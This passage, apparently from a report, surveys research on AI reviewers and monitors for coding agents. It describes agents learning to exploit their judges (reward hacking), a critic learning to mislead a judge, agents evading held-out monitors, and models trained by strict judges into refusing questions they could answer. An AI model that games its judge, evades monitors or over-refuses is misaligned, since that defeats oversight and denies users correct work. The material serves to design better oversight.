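The usual argument for choosing a reviewer from a second developer is that its models learned from different data with different methods, and so will make different mistakes. Both large 2025 studies found that this is less true of better models. In Kim and colleagues' data, accurate models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

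Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and measured how similar their mistakes were. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how much two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree, and a score of zero means the models agree no more than that. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of the probability each model gives to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. They found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

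Strong models may make similar mistakes partly because they get only the hardest questions wrong, and the same questions are hard for all models. This probably isn't the main reason, since Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. Wrong answer keys could also contribute, because two good models that both give the right answer would be recorded as sharing a mistake. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training may make models more alike.

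These studies used models that are now old. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models of widely varying sizes on true-or-false claims. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity, instead of the models' written answers. The table gives the average error correlation between pairs of models.

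| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In every row, errors are less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family, but they are still far from independent. Part of this gap may be due to model size. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, which left much less data, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

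### Why a lower correlation helped so little

With the first type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of false agreement, meaning the share of false claims that both models accepted, fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second type, false agreement was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%).

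The formula for false agreement explains why the gain is so small. About half of the false agreement in this study would have occurred even if the models' errors had been independent, because each model made a fair number of mistakes. Choosing a reviewer from a different model family doesn't reduce that half, and it removes only part of the rest.

For example, suppose an agent's first reviewer and a second reviewer from the same model family each miss 20% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. About 9.8% of faults then get past both. Replacing the second reviewer with an equally good model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Staying within the family and keeping the correlation at 0.36, but using a second reviewer that misses only 15% of faults, lowers it to 8.1%. In this case, a modest improvement in the second reviewer's ability helps about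 as much as switching to another family.

False agreement varied far more between individual pairs than between family averages, ranging from 0.5% to 29% across all the pairs and sets of claims. Gorbett and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a reviewer by measuring its accuracy and its shared errors on material similar to what it will review. A company that picks a model only because it has a different developer could easily end up with a pair that has high false agreement.

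The models in this study judged fixed claims, not each other's work, so the benefit of switching to a different model family could be larger or smaller in a real review.

### Adding more models

If one outside model adds little, a company might try a whole panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges into the number of independent votes that would be worth as much:

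effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

Here k is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average ρ of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected from independent judges.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the best judge beat the panel by more than six percentage points. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers that most people didn't choose. That could make the panel look less independent than it would on questions with clear answers.

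*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same thing on a more factual test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

The payments company could let any model on the panel block a code change, instead of deciding by majority vote. A fault would then get through only if every model missed it. But this rule can also block many good changes, because each model raises some false alarms, and somebody then has to work out which objections are right.

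Adding more models helps less than the correlations between pairs of them suggest. Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers 330 difficult maths problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Eckhardt and Lee had warned of the same problem in separately written programs, since a few inputs can be hard for all of them.

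### When another developer's model is worth using

The advice to use another developer's model is sound when the reviewers are about equally good. Chen found that a varied set of models did better than repeated answers from a single model of similar quality, which agrees with Littlewood and Miller's argument for combining different methods that are equally reliable. The evidence doesn't support choosing a weaker model just because it is different. Codex made Claude's programs worse, and in Song's experiment the smallest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session.

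A company could start by moving the review to a new session, which takes very little effort. It could then test several models on known faults from its agent's past work and keep the one that catches the most faults its existing checks miss. If two models perform about equally well, the one from a different developer than the agent's is probably the better choice.

A model from another developer may still approve the thirty-second rule if both developers trained their models on a lot of code that treats a missing reply as a failure. It may also miss the problem with refunds to another card unless someone who knows the shops tells it which ones are in the EU and what the checkout asks customers.

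## When the monitor was trained with the agent

A company buying a coding agent may hear that the monitor supplied with it was "trained alongside" the agent. The phrase can mean four things, which differ in how easily the two models develop the same blind spot and how much the monitor can learn about the agent's work.

Two of the four involve *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a model attempts many tasks and each attempt gets a score called the *reward*. The training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

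### Four meanings of "trained alongside"

A developer might train one copy of a model to write code and another to check it. Both keep what the original learned, so the monitor may share the agent's blind spots, much as a new session of the agent's own model would. But the monitor may also find the agent's code easy to follow, since it would have written something similar.

Traits can also pass more easily between models that started out the same. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small language models to favour a particular animal, had them write number sequences, and trained other models on them. When the second model began as a copy of the first, its preference for the animal rose above that of every comparison model in 97% of runs, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their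 training data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, typically by less than one point. A monitor that learns to imitate the agent's text could therefore pick up habits that nobody can see in it.

The monitor and the agent may start out as different models but learn from the same documents, or from examples that the same people labelled, and so copy the same errors. The monitor would also learn which tools and house rules the agent works with, so it might raise fewer false alarms of the kind that missing information caused in Song's experiment.

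Judges also tend to favour models trained on text the judges wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found an average favouritism score of 23.6% when the judge had written the training text, 8.9% when a different model from the judge's series had written it, and 2.8% when the writer came from another series in the same family.

When a monitor's verdicts are used as the agent's reward, researchers usually call the monitor a judge. Whenever the judge accepts faulty work, training makes similar work more likely, so the agent can develop the same blind spot as the judge even if they shared none at the start. Training in effect gives the agent a lot of practice at passing the judge, while the judge learns nothing about the agent unless someone updates it.

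The agent and monitor can be two models updated in turn, with the agent training against the monitor and the monitor training on the agent's latest work. This gives the monitor the most current information about the agent's mistakes. But if nobody outside the pair identifies faulty work, the two models can settle on the same mistake. In the most extreme version, a single set of weights does both jobs, so each update to the agent also changes the monitor.

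### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model supplies its own reward:

1. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, made four attempts at each of a set of school maths problems.
2. The same model judged whether each attempt was correct, without seeing the answer key.
3. Training paired accepted attempts with rejected ones and made the model favour the accepted kind.
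4. Zhou then gave the model 1,319 new problems and compared its answers with a key that the judge never saw.

The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. The model had become much better at producing wrong answers that looked right. They were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, but the arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate hardly moved, so using the judge's verdicts as the reward had caused the rise in acceptance.

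Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards. The table gives their miss rates.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B, from Google | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

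These are small models, and Zhou had the agent answer without reasoning first, to lower its accuracy and leave plenty of errors to exploit. The effect also varied between runs, appearing in three out of five when Gemma-3-12B was both agent and judge.

### How large the gap can get

The amount by which a judge overstates an agent's accuracy has a simple limit. Let a be the share of answers that are right, m the judge's miss rate, and r the share of right answers that the judge wrongly rejects. The judge accepts the right answers it doesn't reject, plus the wrong ones it misses:

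acceptance rate = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)m

Subtracting a gives the gap between the judge's verdict and the truth:

gap = (1 − a)m − ar ≤ 1 − a

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and it cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. In Zhou's main experiment, the model started with an accuracy of 0.21, which limited the gap to 0.79. Training brought the gap to 0.74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09.

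A monitor can miss many errors even when the gap between overall acceptance and overall accuracy is small. The judge in that second case still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. If 2% of a coding agent's changes are faulty, the gap can't exceed two percentage points even if the monitor misses every fault. A company that wants to know whether its monitor works therefore needs the miss rate.

### Why agreement between judges did not help

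Requiring three judges from different developers to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers, mainly because training had raised every judge's miss rate. The judges' errors were also correlated, as one would expect from separately trained models, but this explains only a small part of the result. If the three had missed faults independently at these higher rates, 47% of the wrong answers would still have got past all of them.

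Zhou explains this with a model in which all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose each of three judges accepts 30% of clumsy wrong answers and 90% of convincing ones. If the judges err independently within each type of answer, all three accept about 3% of the clumsy answers but 73% of the convincing ones. Training that turns clumsy errors into convincing ones therefore makes the whole panel much more likely to accept them. Plausibility plays the same role as difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's theory of programs that fail together.

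The same argument covers majority votes and any other rule under which an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection. It doesn't cover a reviewer that uses other evidence, for example by running the code.

Using the agreement of all three judges as the reward gave a worse result. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, had no role in this training, yet its miss rate rose from 56% to 85%.

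### Committing first

Zhou then tried to make the judge rely less on the agent's answer. Telling it to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain left its miss rate at 0.719. The rate fell to 0.012 when the judge had to *commit first*, writing down its own answer before comparing it with the agent's, even though the agent's answer was visible throughout. Having the judge solve the problem without seeing the agent's answer worked equally well.

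A judge that works out its own answer independently accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so its miss rate can't be higher than the share of those problems it gets wrong, which was about 7%. The judge told to recompute missed 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times that limit, so it must have let the agent's answer influence its own.

Having the judge commit to its own answer first also worked when its verdicts were used as the training reward. When Zhou trained the model against a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The model's accuracy stayed about the same, so the method kept the model from exploiting the judge but did not make the model better at maths.

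The conditions favoured this method because the model could solve 93% of the problems as a judge, but solved only about 20% as an agent that had to answer without reasoning. An agent working at full strength would leave more of the faults that its judge also finds hard. In a programming test, a small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and a judge chose among them. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap between its verdict and the truth from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). For a judge with 1.7 billion, it raised the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 because that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong.

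The maths problems also had a single correct answer that a program could check, whereas there are many correct ways to write refund code. A monitor could still answer a narrower question before it reads the agent's change, such as what should happen when a bank doesn't reply. Zhou leaves such tests to future work. But a monitor that shares the agent's assumption about missing replies will make the same mistake.

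### What a judge's doubts can teach

A judge can also do damage by rejecting good work. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), Yue and Vance trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to decide when to answer a factual question and when to say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. With a lenient judge, the models learned to answer nearly everything, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter.

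Of the 750 training questions in one set, 17 were about the capital of a state that no longer exists, such as Yugoslavia. Meta's Llama model answered 12 of them correctly, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former capitals that it had previously answered correctly and that were not in the training set. It still answered questions about present-day capitals.

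The judge rated the rejected answers as likely to be correct. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but at this setting it accepted only answers it rated above 98%. Llama could also still answer most of the questions it had refused. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

To check that so few verdicts could have this effect, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers. Llama and the other model, Qwen, then refused the following shares of the former capitals they had got right before training.

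| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges tended to doubt the same answers. The majority rejected 10 or 11 of the 12, and the two models then refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals.

The model learns very little of a judge's knowledge about individual answers. Training with the answer key, or with a much stronger judge, corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. This is because the judge isn't there when the model answers a new question, so the model can use only its own confidence and whatever it can recognise in the question. Learning that "Belgrade" was the right answer for Yugoslavia doesn't help with Austria-Hungary, but the model can apply a rule about former states to both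 because it can recognise that both questions are about them.

Learning which wrong answers a judge accepts on some questions also mostly doesn't help a model get wrong answers accepted on new ones. In one test, the grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, in a pattern no model could detect. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only about 35% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

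Zhou's model, by contrast, became more convincing on problems it had never seen. Yue and Vance found that a judge's preferences about the form of an answer do carry over to new questions, which may partly reconcile the two results. A preference for long answers, for instance, made models write longer answers to everything. Unlike a particular wrong number, a confident, tidy layout can be used on any problem.

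The models' overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't show that the models had lost a whole category of questions. Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by kind of question before training starts, and the model's refusals by kind afterwards. They also found that a model could be trained without a judge, by rewarding it for the answer that most of its own attempts before training agreed on. This worked about as well as the answer key on average, and the model kept roughly nine in ten of the former capitals.

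In the same way, an agent might stop attempting a category of work, such as refunds in foreign currencies, if its monitor had wrongly rejected most of it during training. A person who reviews only what the agent submits would have no reason to notice. This is a guess, because Yue and Vance studied short factual answers. In one attempt to find the effect in a different refusal task, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories.

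### Does a better judge hold out longer?

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on maths problems with a smaller, fixed Gemini model as its judge. The larger model soon learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This happened sooner when they weakened the judge further by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words.

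The speed of judge hacking may depend on how far the judge is ahead of the agent or behind it, or only on how good the judge is. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations with 12 pairings of small agents and judges. In one pairing the judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the agent, and in another 4.9 times, but the second judge was better. If the judge's lead over the agent determined the speed, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. Instead, its miss rate rose halfway from its original level to 100% after about 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the second.

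This favours the judge's own ability as the explanation, though Wang says 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as their agents, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well a weak judge would oversee a strong agent.

Better judges also finished with lower miss rates. Against the same small agent, Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters finished with miss rates of 99%, 86% and 47%. But size predicted miss rates poorly across developers. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters finished at 76%, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge from the Allen Institute for AI finished at 89%.

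In two other experiments, better judges also helped but didn't solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained against a weak judge stopped improving early, while one trained against a strong judge improved until the end. A separate panel still rejected some of the work that the strong judge had started to credit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), agents trained against judges that reason before deciding also did well with a separate, stronger judge, but Wang notes that this was partly because their output misled that judge too.

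A judge's accuracy on a standard test is a poor guide to which of its weaknesses an agent will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* from *exposure*, which is how often the agent produces a certain kind of bad answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts have one flaw, which the judge accepts 20% of the time, and 1% have another, which it accepts 90% of the time. The first flaw earns a reward in 2 attempts out of 100 and the second in about 1, so the agent should exploit the first sooner, although the judge is much worse at catching the second.

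Lyu and colleagues found exploitation in 12 of their 36 main runs. The first flaw exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. All 36 runs used hard problems, where exploiting the judge was often the only way for the agent to earn a reward. The researchers had to plant the flaws in the agent's earlier training because the small model hardly ever produced them by itself.

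### Updating the monitor as the agent changes

There is little direct evidence on monitors that developers update together with an agent that uses tools. The closest experiments concern images, written instructions and mathematics.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) studied models that draw pictures and judge whether a picture matches its description. It compared a judge that never changed with one that shared the generator's weights and so changed with every update. In both cases, the judge's scores rose while independent measures of quality fell. The shared judge did worse because training also damaged its judgement. On a fixed set of good and bad pictures, the shared judge's chance of ranking a good one above a bad one fell from 81% to 63%, while the unchanging judge's stayed at 81%.

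As the generator's pictures changed, the correlation between the unchanging judge's scores and those of an independent panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the judge on new pictures that it had labelled itself helped only briefly, and less each time. Chen and Pan got better results by freezing the judge after a short warm-up and having the panel score one picture in sixteen.

The text model in *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) failed in a similar way when it judged how well it had followed instructions. It could earn more reward by following them better or by judging more leniently, and it drifted towards approving everything. Its score on an independent test fell from 74% to 55%. Dash and colleagues stopped the decline by training the judge on examples with known answers and on the model's latest output, and by penalising approvals of work that had failed overall. The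 score then rose to 77%.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* is the most successful case of updating two models in turn. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to grade proofs, using mathematicians' scores. They used its grades to train a model that writes proofs, then used the new proofs that were hardest to grade to improve the verifier. Another model checked whether the faults the verifier reported were real. In the last two rounds, the process labelled new proofs without human graders, and spot checks found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

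The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university maths competition, with mathematicians assessing its best proofs. It isn't clear how much the updates to the verifier contributed to that score. The project shows that a verifier can start from the same model as the agent, supply the agent's reward and train on the agent's latest work without the collapse that Dash and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that the verifier's standard for a good proof came from mathematicians.

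Kenton and colleagues also used joint training for a critic, which argued to the judge that the agent's solution was wrong. The critic and the agent were the same model in different roles, and training improved both. With the critic's help, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the agent's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher. In preliminary tests, using a critic that didn't train with the agent worked no better than using none, which suggests that it matters whether the critic keeps up with the agent. Without a word limit, though, the critic learned to win by misleading the judge.

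### Keeping one monitor out of training

The reason to use a *held-out* monitor, whose verdicts never affect the agent's reward, is that training can't directly teach the agent to satisfy it. A monitor that does affect the reward may stop being informative. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), one monitor's measure of misbehaviour fell to its lowest possible value during training, even though the agent kept exploiting its task in every run.

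*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of monitors for robots, recommends scoring an agent's work twice, once with the monitor used in training and once with a panel that the agent has never trained against. A good score from the training monitor but not from the panel suggests that the agent has learned to please its monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) separates these roles, using one judge to supply the reward and three other monitors to evaluate the result.

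A monitor can lose this protection without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms on the held-out monitor. That version may be the safest or the best at avoiding detection, and the alarm count doesn't show which. The same problem develops more slowly if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the alarms stop.

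Holding a monitor out of training also isn't enough if it judges work in the same way as the monitor used in training. The fourth judge in Zhou's experiment had no influence on the reward and still missed far more errors after training. A held-out monitor is more useful if it relies on different evidence, for example by running tests or committing to its own answer first.

The main objection to keeping a monitor out of training is that it falls behind as the agent changes, as the unchanging picture judge did. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit their rewards, argues for updating the monitor and the agent together, so that the monitor doesn't face work unlike anything it has seen. But it warns that the two may settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to see.

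Developers can resolve much of this disagreement by training the held-out monitor on the agent's latest work but never training the agent on the monitor's verdicts. The monitor's training labels should come from people, tests or later incidents, because picture judges and text judges both got worse when they were trained on their own verdicts. Tang and colleagues' results are a reason to start the monitor from a different model than the agent's and to train it to classify the agent's work rather than imitate it.

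This takes more work than leaving the monitor unchanged, and the monitor will still be slightly behind the agent, because somebody has to find and label the agent's new mistakes first. Most companies that buy an agent also can't control its training. The payments company could at least ask the developer whether it ever used the monitor's verdicts as part of the agent's reward or to help decide which version to release.

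## What the reviewer should see, and in what order

A company that buys a coding agent usually can't control how the developer trained the monitor, but it can control what each reviewer reads. This makes the choice between a familiar reviewer and an independent one less stark, because the owner of the refund code could write down much of what they know for any reviewer to read.

The page should give the facts of the domain but leave out the argument for the change. For example, some of the shops sell to customers in the EU, and the checkout never asks customers whether a refund may go to another card. Both facts are true whether the agent's change is good or bad. The agent or the owner might argue that the change is right because another card on the same account must belong to the same customer. An outsider who reads that plausible argument first will find it harder to notice the problem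 with closed cards than one who has only the facts.

The two can be hard to separate. If the owner describes the task as dealing with "refunds that failed because the bank didn't answer", they are treating a missing answer as a failure. "Refunds for which the bank hasn't answered" gives the same information without that mistake.

### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have a similar problem. A fingerprint examiner compares a print from a crime scene, called the *trace*, with a suspect's print, called the *reference*. An examiner who studies the reference first may start to see its features in a smudged trace.

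FBI examiners once wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a print from the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, describe several ways bias could have entered. The examiners analysed Mayfield's prints alongside the print from the bombing instead of evaluating each separately first. They knew he was on an FBI watch list, and the colleagues who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion.

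In *sequential unmasking*, which Krane and colleagues proposed in 2008, the examiner documents the trace before seeing the reference. Afterwards the examiner can change anything, as long as the changes go on record. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, since recording a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. Their stricter version, *linear sequential unmasking*, works like this:

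1. The examiner studies the trace without the reference.
2. The examiner writes down what the trace shows and how confident they are.
3. The examiner receives the reference and compares the two.
4. The examiner may revise the original analysis, but only within limits. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or allow additions but no deletions. It might also let examiners revise tentative judgements freely but require a second examiner, who doesn't know the result, to review any change to a confident one.

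A later version extends the method to other information about a case. It ranks each item by how strongly it could push the examiner towards a conclusion, how objective it is and how relevant it is to the task. Ideally, a case manager first removes the irrelevant items, and the examiner then sees the rest in a planned order.

The ranking doesn't always produce one obvious order. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's police interview and a suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the interview transcript, watch the recording and then read the suspect's statement, while 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some considered the recording the most accurate evidence, but others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. Sensible reviewers won't all choose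 the same order, so a company would probably have to choose one and write it down.

### What context does to experts, and what they lose without it

In an early experiment, Dror and Charlton gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the same examiners had judged before. This time, they were led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*.

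The examiners would have changed some of their conclusions anyway. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite another study, in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10% of the time. The effect of the context may therefore be closer to 7 percentage points than 17, and even that is a rough guess, because Dror and Charlton tested only six examiners. There is better evidence that the effect exists than there is for its size. A review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

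Critics of these methods reply that withholding context discards information that makes forensic decisions more accurate. A confession does make it more likely that the suspect left the print. But the court will hear about the confession separately, so if it has also influenced the fingerprint examiner, the court counts it twice, as Dror (2025) points out in *Biased and Biasing*. A company makes the same mistake if it treats the owner's approval and an outsider's approval as two independent opinions when the outsider relied on the owner's explanation.

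*Science, evidence, law, and justice* offers another reply, based on a statistical model by Bill Thompson. In the model, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant context leads examiners to accept weaker matches. Neither reply justifies withholding context that the examiner needs for the task.

Udo, van der Kemp and de Poot (2026), in *Decision-making at the crime scene*, make the objection in this stronger form. They doubt that police could keep all potentially biasing information from investigators until they had assessed a scene, and note that background information can help investigators interpret what they find. They add that nobody has tested the extended version of sequential unmasking on crime scene investigators.

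Their review does describe an experiment that supports giving context late rather than withholding it entirely. Some English investigators learned which traces came from different people before they wrote down what they thought had happened, and others learned it afterwards. The second group reached the correct explanation more often, perhaps because they could test their own idea against the new information.

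Writing down a judgement can also make people cling to it. In another experiment that Udo and colleagues describe, investigators who had mistaken a homicide for a suicide were very confident, and none changed their minds after receiving a report that could have corrected them. Otgaar and colleagues cite a study in which students playing jurors tended to stick to their tentative verdicts. A code reviewer might therefore do better to record observations and questions first and leave "approve" or "reject" until the end.

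### Second readers in breast screening

In 2024, according to Dror, an Oregon court barred prosecutors from saying that a second firearms examiner had verified a finding, because that examiner had known the first one's conclusion. Breast screening provides evidence from many more cases. Two readers usually examine each woman's mammograms, and in some centres the second can see whether the first wanted to recall her for more tests.

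Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. For women attending their first screening, when the first reader wanted a recall, the second agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader did not want a recall, the second asked for one about 2.3% of the time either way. Seeing the first decision thus seemed to influence second readers only when that decision was to recall.

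In England, a third reader or a group settles disagreements, so a second reader who goes along with the first reader's decision to recall a woman prevents that discussion. Centres recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision (3.96% against 4.16%), and a larger share of those women had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%). Screening caught about 82% of cancers in both groups. The differences may be partly due to the centres themselves, because first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader couldn't see their decisions.

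A Dutch study of 87,487 mammograms, *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015), made a fairer comparison by switching between the two methods every month. Cooper and colleagues report that screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader didn't know the first reader's decision and 76% when they did. But more women were recalled under blinded reading (3.3% instead of 2.9%), including more who turned out not to have cancer.

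The two programmes handled disagreement differently. In the Dutch study, one reader's alarm was enough to recall a woman, so an independent second reader could find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. In England, arbitration removed some false alarms. A company that hides one reviewer's verdict from another should decide beforehand whether a single objection blocks a change or whether someone settles the dispute.

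In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) show that an independent second reader can add false alarms as well as catch missed cancers. In 99,013 Dutch screenings, the first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. That is about 13% of the extra recalls, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls.

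### Comments that other reviewers have left

Most code review tools show each reviewer's comments to everyone straight away. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether this steers later reviewers. They had 85 developers review code, some with an earlier comment visible.

People who saw a comment about a kind of bug that reviewers don't normally look for were more likely to find another bug of that kind. A comment about a more familiar kind made no clear difference. Seeing a comment also didn't make people noticeably worse at finding other kinds of bug.

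This fits the screening results better than it first appears, because the mammogram readers saw a colleague's verdict, whereas the developers saw a description of a particular fault, which they could check and look for elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the earlier comment is "looks good to me". A reviewer can form an independent view and still benefit from a reminder by recording their own findings first, then reading the other comments and going through the code again.

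### People who have seen the model's answer

An AI agent's answer can sway even a reviewer who sets out to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then saw an answer from an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They knew the model was usually but not always right. They revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate.

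On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Some took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". About 74% of the final answers were correct, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone.

Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They were no more accurate than the other half, at 73% against 74%. For the answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A company should be wary of letting the agent choose what its reviewer checks.

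Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer, so we can't compare them with people who did the same research without seeing it. Some of the material participants found may simply have been misleading or too hard to understand.

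Giving an estimate first did not protect these participants, although it worked well for AI judges that could solve the problem themselves. Most of the freelancers had little knowledge to base an estimate on. An outsider who knew nothing about refunds would be in the same position, which is a reason to provide facts about the domain before asking for a judgement.

### What Anthropic's classifier reads

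The classifier that approves commands in Claude Code's auto mode sees only part of each session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands the agent proposes to run and their contents. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes to explain itself and the results of the tool calls, such as the text of files and web pages.

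The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something, for example by asserting that the user has already agreed. Removing the tool results keeps out hostile instructions that somebody may have hidden in a file or web page. The company can still give the classifier a list of the code repositories and services it trusts, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim that a destination is internal.

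Anthropic tested two other arrangements. When the classifier also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse at judging actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest such actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for, so it needed to see the user's request as well.

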